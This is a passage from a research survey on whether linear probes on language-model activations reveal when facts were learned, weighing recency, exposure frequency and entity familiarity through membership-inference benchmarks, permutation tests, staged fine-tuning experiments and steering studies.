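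Later work found similar flaws elsewhere. *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained a classifier on images alone, and the classifier usually beat methods that had access to the model under test. The paper also rearranged its data into sets whose images all had the same membership status but came from two sources. A method that can separate the sources in such a set isn't detecting membership. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports that most of the recent text and image benchmarks it examined had severe differences between members and non-members.

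Checking for such differences has since become fairly routine. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a word-count classifier on its test data before running any attacks, and concluded from an AUROC of 0.513 that the groups matched. Strictly, this shows only that word counts cannot separate the groups.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to pass the check. They matched training texts and unseen texts on vocabulary, and where possible on date and quality, until a word-count classifier had an average AUROC of 0.50, or chance. The best membership methods then reached only 0.68. When they deliberately mismatched the groups, scores shifted by as much as 0.42, more than twice the best method's 0.18 margin over chance.

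Dai, Hu and colleagues applied these checks to probes on activations in *From Representation to Readout* (2026). They counted a membership probe as informative only if it beat a text-only classifier and fell to chance with shuffled labels. On a newer version of WikiMIA, a probe on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model met both conditions, with an AUROC of 0.78. On data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, another open model, the best scores ranged from about 0.54 to 0.61.

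Meeting both conditions doesn't establish that a probe detects membership. The WikiMIA groups differ in date, and Qwen2's activations may reveal when a text was written much better than word counts do, so a probe could beat the text-only classifier by dating texts better. A stronger comparison is with a similar model that was never trained on those texts. The untuned model provides this comparison for learning order.

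Dai and colleagues made this comparison in a smaller experiment on mathematics problems, with 32 problems per class in each sample. Probes on the model before the extra training should have scored 0.50, but their AUROC ranged from 0.29 to 0.55 across layers. With shuffled labels, AUROC stayed near 0.50 throughout. Cross-validation on small samples can produce scores below chance, because moving an unusual example into the test set shifts the average of the remaining training examples in the opposite direction. The shuffled-label check alone would not have revealed how unreliable the measurements were. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' data covered thousands of people, so this is much less of a concern for their results.

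### Randomised order

Text-only baselines and matching protect only against differences that can be measured. Randomizing the order of the training data also protects against differences that nobody has measured, because a long text or one about a film star is then as likely to come early as late.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built a fairer membership test using Pythia models, whose training data had been shuffled. Because of the shuffling, texts before any given point in training came from the same distribution as those after it. The researchers took a saved copy of each model from step 97,000 of 143,000 and compared texts it had already trained on with texts it had not yet seen. Text-only classifiers had AUROCs between 0.490 and 0.505. Six published membership methods did not do significantly better than chance on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

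Kuditipudi and colleagues turned random order into a formal test. They imagined a developer, Alice, who suspects that Bob's model is a modified copy of hers. Alice knows the position of every text in her training run, and can find out what probability Bob's model gives to each. The hypothesis she wants to reject is that Bob's model is independent of her run. She can test it with a permutation test:

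1. Calculate the rank correlation between the texts' probabilities and their true positions.
2. Shuffle the positions at random among the texts and calculate the correlation again. Repeat this *m* times.
3. Count the number *k* of shuffles that gave a correlation at least as high as the true order did. The p-value is (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 1).

If none of 99 shuffles gives a correlation as high as the true order does, the p-value is 1/100. Unlike most statistical tests, this one makes no assumptions about how the data are distributed, and it is exact as long as Alice shuffled her training data. If Bob's model is independent of her run, her true order is one of 100 random orders, so it has exactly a 1 in 100 chance of giving the highest correlation, with any ties broken at random. Some texts are far easier to predict than others, but this doesn't bias the test because chance alone decided whether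 they came early or late.

A p-value of 10⁻⁸ would take around 100 million shuffles, so Kuditipudi and colleagues used a shortcut. When there is no real relationship, the distribution of a rank correlation *ρ* over *n* texts is known, and the correlation converts to a score

$$t=\rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

Suppose *ρ* is 0.01. With 10,000 texts, *t* is about 1, and a result at least that high would occur by chance 16% of the time. With a million texts, *t* is about 10 and the p-value is around 10⁻²³. The researchers used up to a million short sequences from each training run, so even such faint correlations could be clearly significant. They also subtracted the log-probability that an unrelated reference model gave to each text. This removed much of the variation in how predictable the texts were, and cut the amount of text needed about tenfold.

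Six fine-tuned models had p-values above 10⁻⁸. Four of them were Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters, the smallest size tested. Fine-tuning had badly damaged three of those four, making their predictions on ordinary text much worse. Every OLMo model had a p-value below 10⁻⁴, and all but three had p-values below 10⁻¹³. The independently trained Pythia model was a negative control, and its correlation almost vanished.

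These results concern the probabilities a model assigns to text, not its activations. They show that training order leaves a trace in the weights that still affects the output after further fine-tuning, but they don't show that a linear probe could find it. They also concern individual passages, whereas facts about a famous person are scattered throughout pretraining, so there is no single position in the training order to compare them with.

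A probe study could use the same kind of test, though. The experimenter would assign people to stages at random before training and record the probe's accuracy, then shuffle the stage labels 999 times, retrain the probe each time, and count how often it did at least as well. If the stage had made no difference to the activations, the true labels would be equivalent to another random shuffle. The shuffled-label check of Krasheninnikov and colleagues is equivalent to one shuffle in this procedure. Without random assignment, the same calculation would show only that the two groups of people differed in some way.

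In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment of this kind on real documents. They sorted documents into 7,814 pairs similar in source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair. They then repeated the final 50-billion-token stage of pretraining for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with the chosen documents added. They compared the result with the official model, which was trained on the same data in the same order but without the added documents.

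In each of 4,832 pairs of documents new to the model, a coin toss decided which one the model was exposed to. A single exposure raised the average probability of each token by about 2.2% relative to the other document in the pair. If exposure had no effect, the two documents' scores would have been the same whichever way the coin landed, so the researchers randomly reversed the sign of the difference in each pair to see what chance would produce. The real average difference was 40 standard deviations from the chance result.

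The pairing was essential because scientific papers that the researchers had left out of training also became more probable, since the model had trained on similar papers. This indirect gain was larger than the effect of training on a particular paper. Similarly, if the stages of a learning-order study cover different subjects, a probe might detect how recently the model trained on a fact's subject rather than on the fact itself.

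Randomizing the order of documents doesn't show why a late position matters. In this stage of OLMo's training, the learning rate fell steadily to zero, so a late document was more recent but also changed the weights less. The initial effect of a document fell from 0.084 nats (units of log-probability) per token in the first 4,000 updates to 0.022 after update 20,000, while the share of that effect that survived to the end of training rose from 21% to 82%. Multiplying each initial effect by its surviving share gives about 0.018 nats per token in both cases. Early and late documents therefore had almost the same effect on the finished model, even though timing strongly affected how much it learned from them and how much it forgot.

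## Experiments that change how often and how recently a fact is trained on

Because the model trains on every alias 20 times in the main experiment, frequency can't explain the probe's success. The probe might still respond to frequency if frequency varied. Suppose that an alias's average position along the probe's direction is

$$s=\alpha R+\beta A$$

where *R* measures how recently the model trained on the alias and *A* measures how much it trained on it. When *A* is the same for every alias, the term β*A* adds the same amount to every position, and the probe's offset cancels it. The results would look the same whether β were zero or very large, so an experimenter who wants to know β has to change *A*. The answer matters to anyone who applies the probe outside the experiment, where some facts occur far more often than others.

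Comparing common facts with rare ones is a poor substitute for changing how often a fact is trained on, because common and rare facts usually differ in other ways too. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, reduced this problem by keeping the sentence the same and changing the model. The OLMo-2 and Pythia model families were trained on different public text collections, so a sentence can be common in one and rare in the other. Nik Khah counted the copies of 747 sentences from six novels in both collections, and tested whether the family with relatively more copies of a sentence also had a relatively lower loss (prediction error) on it. Among sentences from the same novel, the correlation was only −0.08. Across whole novels, it was −0.94 for models of about 7 billion parameters, but that figure rests on six data points and probably reflects how well each family handles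 particular authors' prose rather than an effect of exposure.

In fine-tuning, the experimenter can set the exposure directly.

### Retraining on an earlier set

After six stages of training, D1 is both the first dataset the model saw and the one it saw least recently. The order of the centroids could therefore reflect either when the model first saw each dataset or when it last saw it. To separate these two explanations, Krasheninnikov and colleagues added a seventh stage that trained the model again on one of the six datasets.

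A second round of training on D2 moved its centroid from between those of D1 and D3 to the most recent end of the axis, beyond D6. Retraining doesn't change when the model was first trained on D2, so the axis can't be tracking time since first exposure.

In the seventh stage, sets that had originally followed the retrained one sometimes moved along with it and ended up in reverse order. After retraining on D4, for example, D5 could lie closer to the recent end than D6, although the model had trained on D6 later. If the order had reflected only recency, D6 would have stayed ahead, because the seventh stage included neither set.

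Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) offer a possible explanation in *Reawakening knowledge*. They fine-tuned Pythia-1B on 100 news articles in a fixed order, with ten training steps on each, and went through the list five times. As expected, the model got worse at predicting the first article while it trained on the others. In the second pass, however, it began to improve again after about the sixtieth article, and it regained more than half of the lost performance before it trained on the first article again. This recovery did not happen when each pass used a new random order. Training on an article also improved predictions of the previous article nearly as much as predictions of the next one, which suggests that the model learns similar representations for neighbouring articles.

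If the same is true of datasets, retraining on D4 would help the model recover D5, its neighbour, more than D6, and so put D5 ahead. However, Yang and colleagues observed this recovery after repeated passes through the same sequence, and the six-stage model had gone through its sequence only once.

### Training for longer, with and without repetition

Retraining changes the amount of training as well as its recency. If the seventh stage ran for the usual five epochs, the retrained aliases had 40 exposures and the others had 20. The extra exposure alone could have moved the centroid.

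Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether the amount of training matters by training one stage for 15 epochs instead of five, which gave each of its aliases 60 exposures. That stage's centroid moved further towards the recent end of the axis, and the gap between it and the previous stage's centroid widened. So β is not zero, and the axis reflects how much the model trained on a set as well as how recently.

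However, the centroids still fell in the order of training, even though one set's exposure was tripled within a single stage. Returning to a set in a later stage only doubled its exposure, but moved its centroid to the recent end. This suggests that recency accounts for most of the movement in the retraining experiment. The comparison is valid only if the 15-epoch stage was not the last, because the last stage's centroid lies at the recent end anyway. A cleaner test would train one model on D2 for ten consecutive epochs in the second stage, and another for five epochs in the second stage and five in the seventh.

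Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect that a large enough imbalance would reverse the order, for instance if a 30-epoch stage came before a three-epoch stage. They do not report testing this.

The signal might depend on the model seeing identical sentences five times. Pretraining typically goes through the text only once, so we could learn little about ordinary models from a signal that needed exact repetition. To test this, the team wrote 20 different examples about each person instead of four, in the more varied natural style, and trained each stage for a single epoch. Probe accuracy was the same as for the original natural-style data. The model still saw each alias 20 times, so the experiment doesn't show whether one or two mentions would be enough.

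The number of exposures is also only a rough measure of the amount of training. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured the loss of finished models on each batch of their own training data, in the order they were trained on it. In one model with 610 million parameters, the learning rate fell to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The finished model had the lowest loss on data from before the drop, and did worse on the data it was trained on last. The researchers then trained ten more models, placing the same computer code in a different tenth of each model's training data. The model that best predicted code had been trained on that code at the point where the first model's loss was lowest.

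With a schedule like this, 15 epochs late in training might affect the model less than five epochs earlier. A probe that responds to how well the model retained a fact could then label facts from the middle of training as the most recent. The constant learning rate in the main experiments avoids this problem. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also turned off weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step and so fades older updates.

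### Mixed training after the six stages

How recently and how often the model was trained on a fact still do not explain everything the probes detect. After the six stages, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model for another 30 epochs on all six datasets shuffled together, which gave every alias 120 exposures on top of the original 20. By the end, the model had seen the aliases in D1 and D6 equally often and, on average, equally recently.

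The probe's accuracy at distinguishing D1 from D6 fell substantially but stayed above chance. If the axis reflected only the latest exposure, accuracy should have fallen to 50%, as it did when the team mixed the data from the start.

| Dataset | After six stages | After 30 further mixed epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | over 90% | about 63% |
| Natural-style | about 80% | about 60% |

These are the highest accuracies across layers and positions, but they are unlikely to be due to luck, since the best of 240 probes guessing at random would typically reach only about 54%. The team trained new probes at every checkpoint, so the accuracies measure how much information remained, whether or not it had moved. At least some of it seems to have stayed in place, because the centroids had moved closer together but still fell in their original order along the original axis.

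Perhaps the axis tracks the average time of all exposures, instead of the latest one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this more plausible but doubt that it is right either, and a rough calculation shows why. Each of the six stages took about 417 weight updates, so the average exposure of an alias in D6 came about 2,083 updates later than that of an alias in D1. Mixed training adds exposures with the same average timing to both sets, which dilutes the difference. After *k* mixed epochs, the remaining gap is

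$$2083\times\frac{5}{5+k}$$

The gap is about 1,040 updates after five epochs and 300 after 30. Accuracy stayed mostly flat after the first few epochs, but it should have kept falling between the fifth and the thirtieth if it depended on the gap.

The team suggests that gradient descent, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, wouldn't tend to erase a distinction that doesn't interfere with correct answers. On this view, part of what the probe reads is left over from the original sequence and survives later training that treats all the sets alike.

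It may seem odd that order should leave any trace when two sets have had equal exposure. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, gives the mathematics for a simple case. Take two data sources, A and B, and a model that makes one small training step of size η on each. Let *g* be the gradient for each source at the starting weights θ₀, and *H* the matrix that describes how this gradient changes as the weights move. The step on A moves the weights by −η*g*<sub>A</sub>, which changes the gradient for B to about *g*<sub>B</sub> − η*H*<sub>B</sub>*g*<sub>A</sub>. The weights after both steps are then approximately

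$$\theta_{AB}\approx\theta_0-\eta g_A-\eta g_B+\eta^2H_Bg_A$$

Training in the opposite order gives the same expression with A and B swapped. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\approx\eta^2\,(H_Bg_A-H_Ag_B)$$

which is usually not zero. Sweeney trained pairs of models in opposite orders and used this formula to work out which was which. The answer was right in 92% of cases across four language models. The trace faded with further training. The method compares the weights of two models and requires the two data sources, so it doesn't show that a probe could find the trace in one model's activations.

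Pretraining provides similar evidence of persistence. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the probabilities the finished OLMo-7B model gave to training texts correlated with the order of the texts in its first pass through the data (p < 10⁻¹⁰), even though it had trained on another 544 billion tokens after that pass. They also trained a very small model for ten passes over the same 50,000 stories, reshuffling them for each pass. The finished model's probabilities generally correlated with the order of each of the last four or five passes, including passes after which it had seen every story again in a different order.

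### Putting every person in both stages

In the main experiment, everything the model learned about an alias came from one stage. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ran a two-stage version in which every person's alias appeared in both stages, but with different questions in each. For example, the model might learn in the first stage when sjdhf was born and in the second what sjdhf did. The probe was then used to classify which stage a particular question about an alias came from. It could not do this from when the model had seen the alias, because that was the same for every alias. The test prompts were the training questions, whereas the other experiments used a new question.

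Probes reached only about 60% accuracy, compared with over 90% when each person belonged to one stage. The signal disappeared after mixed training. The main probe therefore seems to rely mostly on a signal attached to the entity. The activations carry far more information about when the model encountered an entity than about when it learned a particular fact about that entity.

The two signals may differ more in initial strength than in how long they last. In the main experiment, mixed training reduced accuracy from about 40 points above chance to 13, or roughly a third of the original margin. If the weaker signal faded at the same rate, its margin would shrink from 10 points to about three, which would be hard to tell from luck. The model also trained less on each item. If the stages ran for the usual five epochs, it trained on each question five times, compared with 20 times for each alias.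 Since the amount of training affects the main axis, this alone could have weakened the signal.

The result is relevant to whether a model could recognise inserted beliefs. A developer may want to change what a model believes about something it already knows, such as a famous person's birthplace. This is more like the design with every person in both stages than like teaching the model a new alias. A probe for learning order, or a model using the same information, would probably be much less accurate at recognising such a belief than the headline 90%.

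### When order and amount vary together

An invented example shows how an effect of training amount can easily be mistaken for an effect of training order. Suppose a model learned some facts early and others late, and trained on some for five epochs and on others for 15. The table gives each group's average position along the probe's axis, with higher numbers nearer the recent end. Each row is based on a different assumption about what the axis responds to.

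| What moves facts along the axis | Early, 5 epochs | Early, 15 epochs | Late, 5 epochs | Late, 15 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order only | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Amount only | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Both | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Suppose that all the early facts had five epochs and all the late ones had 15, so that the two middle columns are missing. Every row would then show positions 1 and 5, a gap of 4. An experimenter would attribute this gap to order, although order might account for all of it, half of it or none. If instead the early facts had 15 epochs and the late ones had five, the bottom row would show no gap. The experimenter would conclude that order has no effect on position, even though it shifts every fact by 2.

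With all four groups, the experimenter can calculate each effect separately. In the bottom row, late facts are 2 further along than early ones, both with five epochs (3 − 1) and with 15 (5 − 3), so the effect of order is 2. Facts with 15 epochs are also 2 further along than facts with five, whether they were trained on early or late, so the effect of amount is 2 as well.

The experiments of Krasheninnikov and colleagues rule out the first two rows. Position on the axis can't depend only on the amount of exposure, because stages with equal exposure still lie apart, or only on order, because the 15-epoch stage moved. The real axis must be more like the bottom row, although the two effects need not be equal or additive. A fact at position 3 could be an old one that the model trained on heavily or a recent one that it trained on lightly. When facts have had unequal exposure, we can't tell which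 from the probe's output.

Something very similar happens with what a model can recall. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned models on data that included canaries, which are made-up records containing a secret, in this case a four-digit code. They varied how many times each canary appeared and at what point in training. To measure memorisation, they ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave them, and scored the correct code by its rank *r*:

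$$\text{score}=\log_2 10{,}000-\log_2 r$$

A code in first place scores about 13.3, and one halfway down the list scores 1. More repetitions and later placement in training each raised the score. Canaries that appeared only a few times, but very late, could score higher than ones that appeared much more often earlier in training. You therefore can't tell from a high score whether the model saw a record often or recently.

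The score also depended on the other canaries in the data. Canaries that appeared twice scored well above the baseline when Qwen3-1.7B trained on a mixture of canaries that appeared between two and 64 times, but no better than the baseline when every canary appeared twice. Retraining the six-stage model on one dataset could also change the positions of others. An experimenter who compares a run of five-epoch stages with a separate run of 15-epoch stages could therefore mistake the effect of the other data for the effect of the amount of training.

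A better experiment would vary the number of training examples per alias within each stage of a single run. The experimenter could randomly assign half the aliases in each stage 12 training examples each and the other half four each. Over five epochs, the two groups would get 60 and 20 exposures per alias, with the same stage, learning rate and surrounding data.

Such a run could also show whether a different probe would separate order from amount. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the effect of the 15-epoch stage along only one axis, but order and amount might shift the activations in different directions. If they do, a probe trained to predict order from all four groups could find a direction along which amount makes no difference. If both shift the activations in the same direction, no linear probe can separate them. With the positions in the bottom row of the table and no variation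 within groups, early facts with 15 epochs and late facts with five would lie at the same point, so the best possible accuracy would be 75%.

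## Frequency and familiarity in ordinary pretraining data

Experimenters can show a model every made-up alias 20 times, but they can't control how often real names such as Cleopatra appeared in its pretraining data. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted mentions of 2,000 entities in OLMo's pretraining data, including aliases such as "US" for the United States. A few entities had very many mentions, and most had comparatively few. If activations reflect these differences, a probe meant to detect the order in which a model learned natural facts could be detecting frequency instead.

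### How frequency shapes activations

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found that frequency has a strong effect on how models represent facts. They studied facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, "has the capital" and Paris. For each relation, they tested whether a single linear formula could take the place of the model's own computation from subject to object. The formula, called a linear relational embedding, is

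$$\hat{o}=Ws+b$$

Here *s* is the activation at the subject's name in an earlier layer, and *ô* estimates the later activation *o* from which the model predicts the object. The researchers fitted *W* and *b* from eight examples of the relation. For each example, they calculated the Jacobian, a matrix that gives how fast each number in *o* changes with each number in *s*. *W* is the average of these matrices, rescaled by a constant, and *b* is the average of *o* minus the Jacobian times *s*.

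They scored the result in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of other subjects for which the formula gives the same answer as the full model. Causality tests the formula in reverse. To make the model answer "Rome" for France, one calculates the change in *s* that should turn the activation for Paris into the one for Rome,

$$\Delta s=W^{+}(o_{\text{Rome}}-o_{\text{Paris}})$$

where *W*⁺ is an approximate inverse of *W*. One then adds this change to the activation for France and checks whether the model does answer "Rome".

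OLMo's developers have published its training data in order, so Merullo and colleagues could count how often each subject and object had occurred together in the training batches by any point in training. The correlation between these counts and the quality of the linear representation was 0.82. Relations whose subjects and objects had co-occurred at least about 1,000 to 4,000 times, depending on the model, consistently had good linear representations, although some rarer relations had them too.

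The threshold was the same whether the model reached it early or late in training, so the quality of a linear representation seems to depend on how many times the model trained on the facts, and hardly at all on when. A probe that picked up this quality would be measuring frequency, even if its labels were "early" and "late".

The researchers also used activations to estimate how often terms had occurred in the pretraining data. They trained a regression model to predict a term's count from measures of how well the linear formulas worked for facts involving it. About 70% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count. Predictions of how often two terms had occurred together were much less accurate. The method transferred between OLMo and GPT-J, an older open model trained on a different text collection.

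A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is enough to distinguish a film star from a medieval bishop, so frequency is a serious rival explanation for any order probe's results on natural facts. The regression doesn't show that a linear probe could find frequency in a single activation, because its inputs came from a more elaborate analysis. Studies of how models represent familiar names, discussed below, provide more direct evidence.

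### Why frequent facts are also early facts

Frequency matters partly because it is closely linked to learning order in ordinary pretraining. Suppose that *n* mentions of a fact fall at random points in a training run. On average, the *k*th mention comes a fraction *k*/(*n* + 1) of the way through. If a model needs 1,000 mentions to learn a fact well, frequency largely determines when it does so.

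| Total mentions | First mention | 1,000th mention | Last mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% of the way through | never | 90% |
| 1,999 | 0.05% | 50% | 99.95% |
| 99,999 | 0.001% | 1% | 99.999% |

Common facts first appear earlier in training, are learned earlier and last appear later than rare ones. A probe trained to predict first exposure could therefore succeed by labelling common facts "early", and one trained to predict recency could succeed by labelling the same facts "late".

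Comparing facts with equal counts removes this link, but for common facts it also removes nearly all the variation in order. The position of the last mention has a standard deviation of about 9% of the training run for facts with nine mentions, but only 0.1% for facts with 999. A study of order in shuffled pretraining data would therefore have to focus on rare facts, where any trace is likely to be faint.

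Familiarity can also affect when a model learns a fact in fine-tuning, even if it trains on every fact equally often. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the identification codes of 800 medical terms, all of which appeared in every epoch. Before fine-tuning, they sampled 50 answers for each term and recorded whether the model ever produced the right code. Terms with at least one correct sample took 2.9 epochs to learn on average, and the others took 11.4.

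After adjustment for three measures of frequency, a code that the model had partly known before was still about 2.7 times as likely to be the next one learned at any given time. Terms with more entries in a curated disease database were learned sooner, but the number of times a term occurred in biomedical articles made no significant difference. Adjusting only for raw word counts would have missed much of the effect of familiarity.

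If an experimenter labels a fact "early" because the model answered correctly after a few epochs, the label partly reflects what the model already knew. Krasheninnikov and colleagues avoided this by using aliases the model had never encountered before and labelling them by when the model trained on them.

### Directions for known and unknown names

Before anyone looked for learning order in a model's activations, researchers had found that activations reveal whether the model knows a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the cases in between.

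They then looked for the difference with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large dictionary. Across all four entity types, one latent was active almost only on known entities and another almost only on unknown ones. The unknown-entity latent responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men", while the known-entity latent responded to the correct names.

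Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether these directions affected the model's behavior. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities and steered it by adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the activations. Adding the unknown-entity latent made the model refuse to answer nearly every question. Adding the known-entity latent slightly reduced refusals, and in one example the model invented facts about a non-existent player. They used ten random latents as a control. Altering the weights so that no part of the model could write to the unknown-entity direction greatly reduced refusals. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

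The titles of known and unknown films differ in frequency, and often in spelling or length. Later studies have controlled for some of these differences. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) compared famous, obscure and invented Polish names using Bielik, a family of Polish language models. For athletes, token count alone separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of up to 0.68. Simple measures of how concentrated the activations were separated famous from obscure names with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00. Both of those groups were real names, so the result could not be explained by some names sounding invented.

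Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, then tested whether familiarity comes in degrees. The dataset contained 1,200 real entities in ten popularity bands based on Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented names with similar token counts. On the largest model from each of four families, a linear probe separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. A classifier that used only the letters of the name reached 0.79, so spelling could explain much of this result, but not all.

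Among the real names, the probe's score rose with popularity in the Polish-adapted models, with average rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3, the correlation was at most 0.11. After additional pretraining on Polish text, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another. The two versions of each model shared a tokeniser and an architecture, so the form of the names can't explain the increase.

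This comparison is good evidence that exposure affects the familiarity signal, but it doesn't separate frequency from recency. The extra Polish text came at the end of training, so the models had trained on Polish names both more often and more recently. We would expect the same rise if the probe were partly detecting how recently a model had trained on each name.

Later steering experiments have given less consistent results than the detection experiments. Brzezinka added a familiarity direction to the activations of Gemma-4-12B while it answered questions about athletes. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%, and steering the other way cut refusals about unfamiliar ones from 73% to zero. Random directions of the same size only garbled the output. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the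 opposite in Gemma 2 2B. A probe separated real from invented entities perfectly from layer 5 onwards, but adding the average difference between the two groups reduced refusals when it should have increased them. The studies used different models, layers and questions, so they don't directly contradict each other.

Steering is also a weak test of how a model normally works, because it can push activations far outside their usual range. Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as long as the activations themselves. Brzezinka used much shorter vectors but applied them at every position. The vector that eliminated refusals was about 13% of an activation's length, and the one that raised refusals to 100% was about 39%.

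Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, retested Ferrando and colleagues' latents using only values that occur naturally. They paired each question about a known entity with a similar one about an unknown entity, copied the latent's value from the second into the first, and measured

$$\rho_{\text{install}}=\frac{\text{change in refusals after copying}}{\text{natural difference in refusals between the two questions}}$$

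A value of 1 would mean that the latent alone reproduces the whole difference. The actual value was small, although extreme steering still worked. Che and Li also tested a direction computed from the average difference between known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying in the "unknown" value had a strong effect, but replacing the "unknown" value with the "known" one did little to prevent refusals. Gemma 2 2B showed roughly the reverse pattern. A model can carry the same information in several places, so removing one copy may change little even if the model uses that copy.

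### Seen and never-seen aliases

If activations distinguish known from unknown names, the trace of learning order might be part of the same signal. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this with copies of the model saved at the end of each training stage. Every copy saved before the sixth stage had been trained on the aliases in D1 but not those in D6. They averaged the difference between the centroids of the D1 and D6 activations over these copies to get an axis from "never seen" to "seen".

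The centroids also fell in training order along this axis, although the team had built it without comparing earlier and later stages. Aliases from earlier stages lay nearer the never-seen end than aliases from recent stages.

The original axis, based on D1 and D6 after all six stages, gave similar results. After each stage, the dataset the model had just finished lay at the recent end, and datasets it had not yet trained on lay at the opposite end. From the fourth stage onwards, D1 was at about the same position as those untrained datasets. D1 was still clearly distinct from them on the seen-against-never-seen axis, so the model had retained some trace of it.

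Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two readings. Models may encode something like a timeline, and earlier researchers had found its coarsest division, between names the model had encountered and names it had not. Alternatively, both results may reflect confidence. The model would be least confident about new aliases, somewhat more confident about old ones, and most confident about recent ones. Matching early and late facts on confidence tests part of this second reading.

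The direction's likely origin gives some reason to doubt that it represents a timeline. The lines of centroids from separate fine-tuning runs were roughly parallel, and the team suspects this is because the direction already existed in the pretrained model. Tracking recency could improve a model's predictions during pretraining if documents on the same topic tended to appear close together, because recent topics would then be more likely to recur. But the team acknowledges that this would require pretraining data in a non-random order, which makes the explanation less plausible. Tracking familiarity is useful whatever the order, because a model can make better predictions if it distinguishes names it has learned facts about from names it hasn't. Fine-tuning therefore seems more likely to have shifted aliases along an existing familiarity direction than along an existing timeline.

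Suppose that each exposure makes an alias more familiar and that this familiarity fades as the model trains on other things. This would explain why retraining on a dataset moves it to the recent end, and why 15 epochs move it further than five. The results of the mixed training that followed the six stages are harder to explain this way. On the original axis, D1 had faded to the level of unseen aliases within about 1,250 weight updates, but some difference between D1 and D6 remained after 15,000 updates of equal exposure. A single fading quantity can't easily account for both results. Familiarity may explain most of the signal while something else preserves a weaker trace of the original order.

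Real names would be a more direct test. An experimenter could ask the fine-tuned model the same test question about famous and obscure people who were not in the fine-tuning data, and project the activations onto the order axis. If the axis tracked recency alone, famous and obscure names should both lie near the old end, because fine-tuning came after all of pretraining. If famous names lay near the recent end, it would be tracking familiarity. The names would need equal token counts and, ideally, a known frequency in pretraining. Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not report such a test.

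### Adjusting for frequency by regression

When experimenters can't equalise frequency, they can measure it and adjust for it in the analysis. Mehri and Schütze (2026) do this in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, though they study instead which facts help a model learn new ones.

In one experiment, researchers took relations that models already knew, such as the continent of a city, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary animal. If "crab" replaced Europe, it became the answer for both Paris and Munich. After fine-tuning the models on some of the cities, the researchers tested whether they gave the right animal for the others. They also measured how accurately a linear probe could predict the original answers from activations before fine-tuning. Across 70 relations, the two accuracies were strongly correlated in each of eleven models.

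The two correlated measures could both be high just because a relation involves famous places. Mehri and Schütze therefore recalculated the correlation while holding constant four other properties of each relation: the model's accuracy on the original facts, the number of possible answers, the number of subjects used for fine-tuning, and the subjects' average log frequency in Dolma, an open collection of pretraining text.

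| Held constant | Correlation, lowest to highest across models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Accuracy on the original facts | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Number of answers | 0.77 to 0.88 |
| Number of subjects | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Frequency in Dolma | 0.85 to 0.91 |
| All four together | 0.70 to 0.82 |

The separate adjustments show that frequency explains very little of the relationship. The joint adjustment for all four properties was still necessary, because it lowered the correlation by more than any single adjustment did.

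An order probe on natural facts could use the same method. For two measured quantities *x* and *y*, such as a fact's true position in training and its score on the probe, the correlation with a third quantity *z* held constant is

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose that log frequency has a correlation of 0.7 with position and 0.8 with the probe's score, and that the probe detects only frequency. Position and score will then have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which looks like good evidence for a trace of order. The correlation falls to zero when frequency is held constant.

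This adjustment works only if the counts are accurate. If random error accounts for 30% of the variance in the measured log counts, their correlations with position and score fall to about 0.59 and 0.67. The adjusted correlation between position and score is then 0.28 instead of zero, which an experimenter could easily mistake for a real effect of order. Such errors are hard to avoid, because people can go by several names and share names with others, and the text available for counting may not be what the model trained on. Mehri and Schütze used counts from a single collection as a proxy for the training data of eleven different models.

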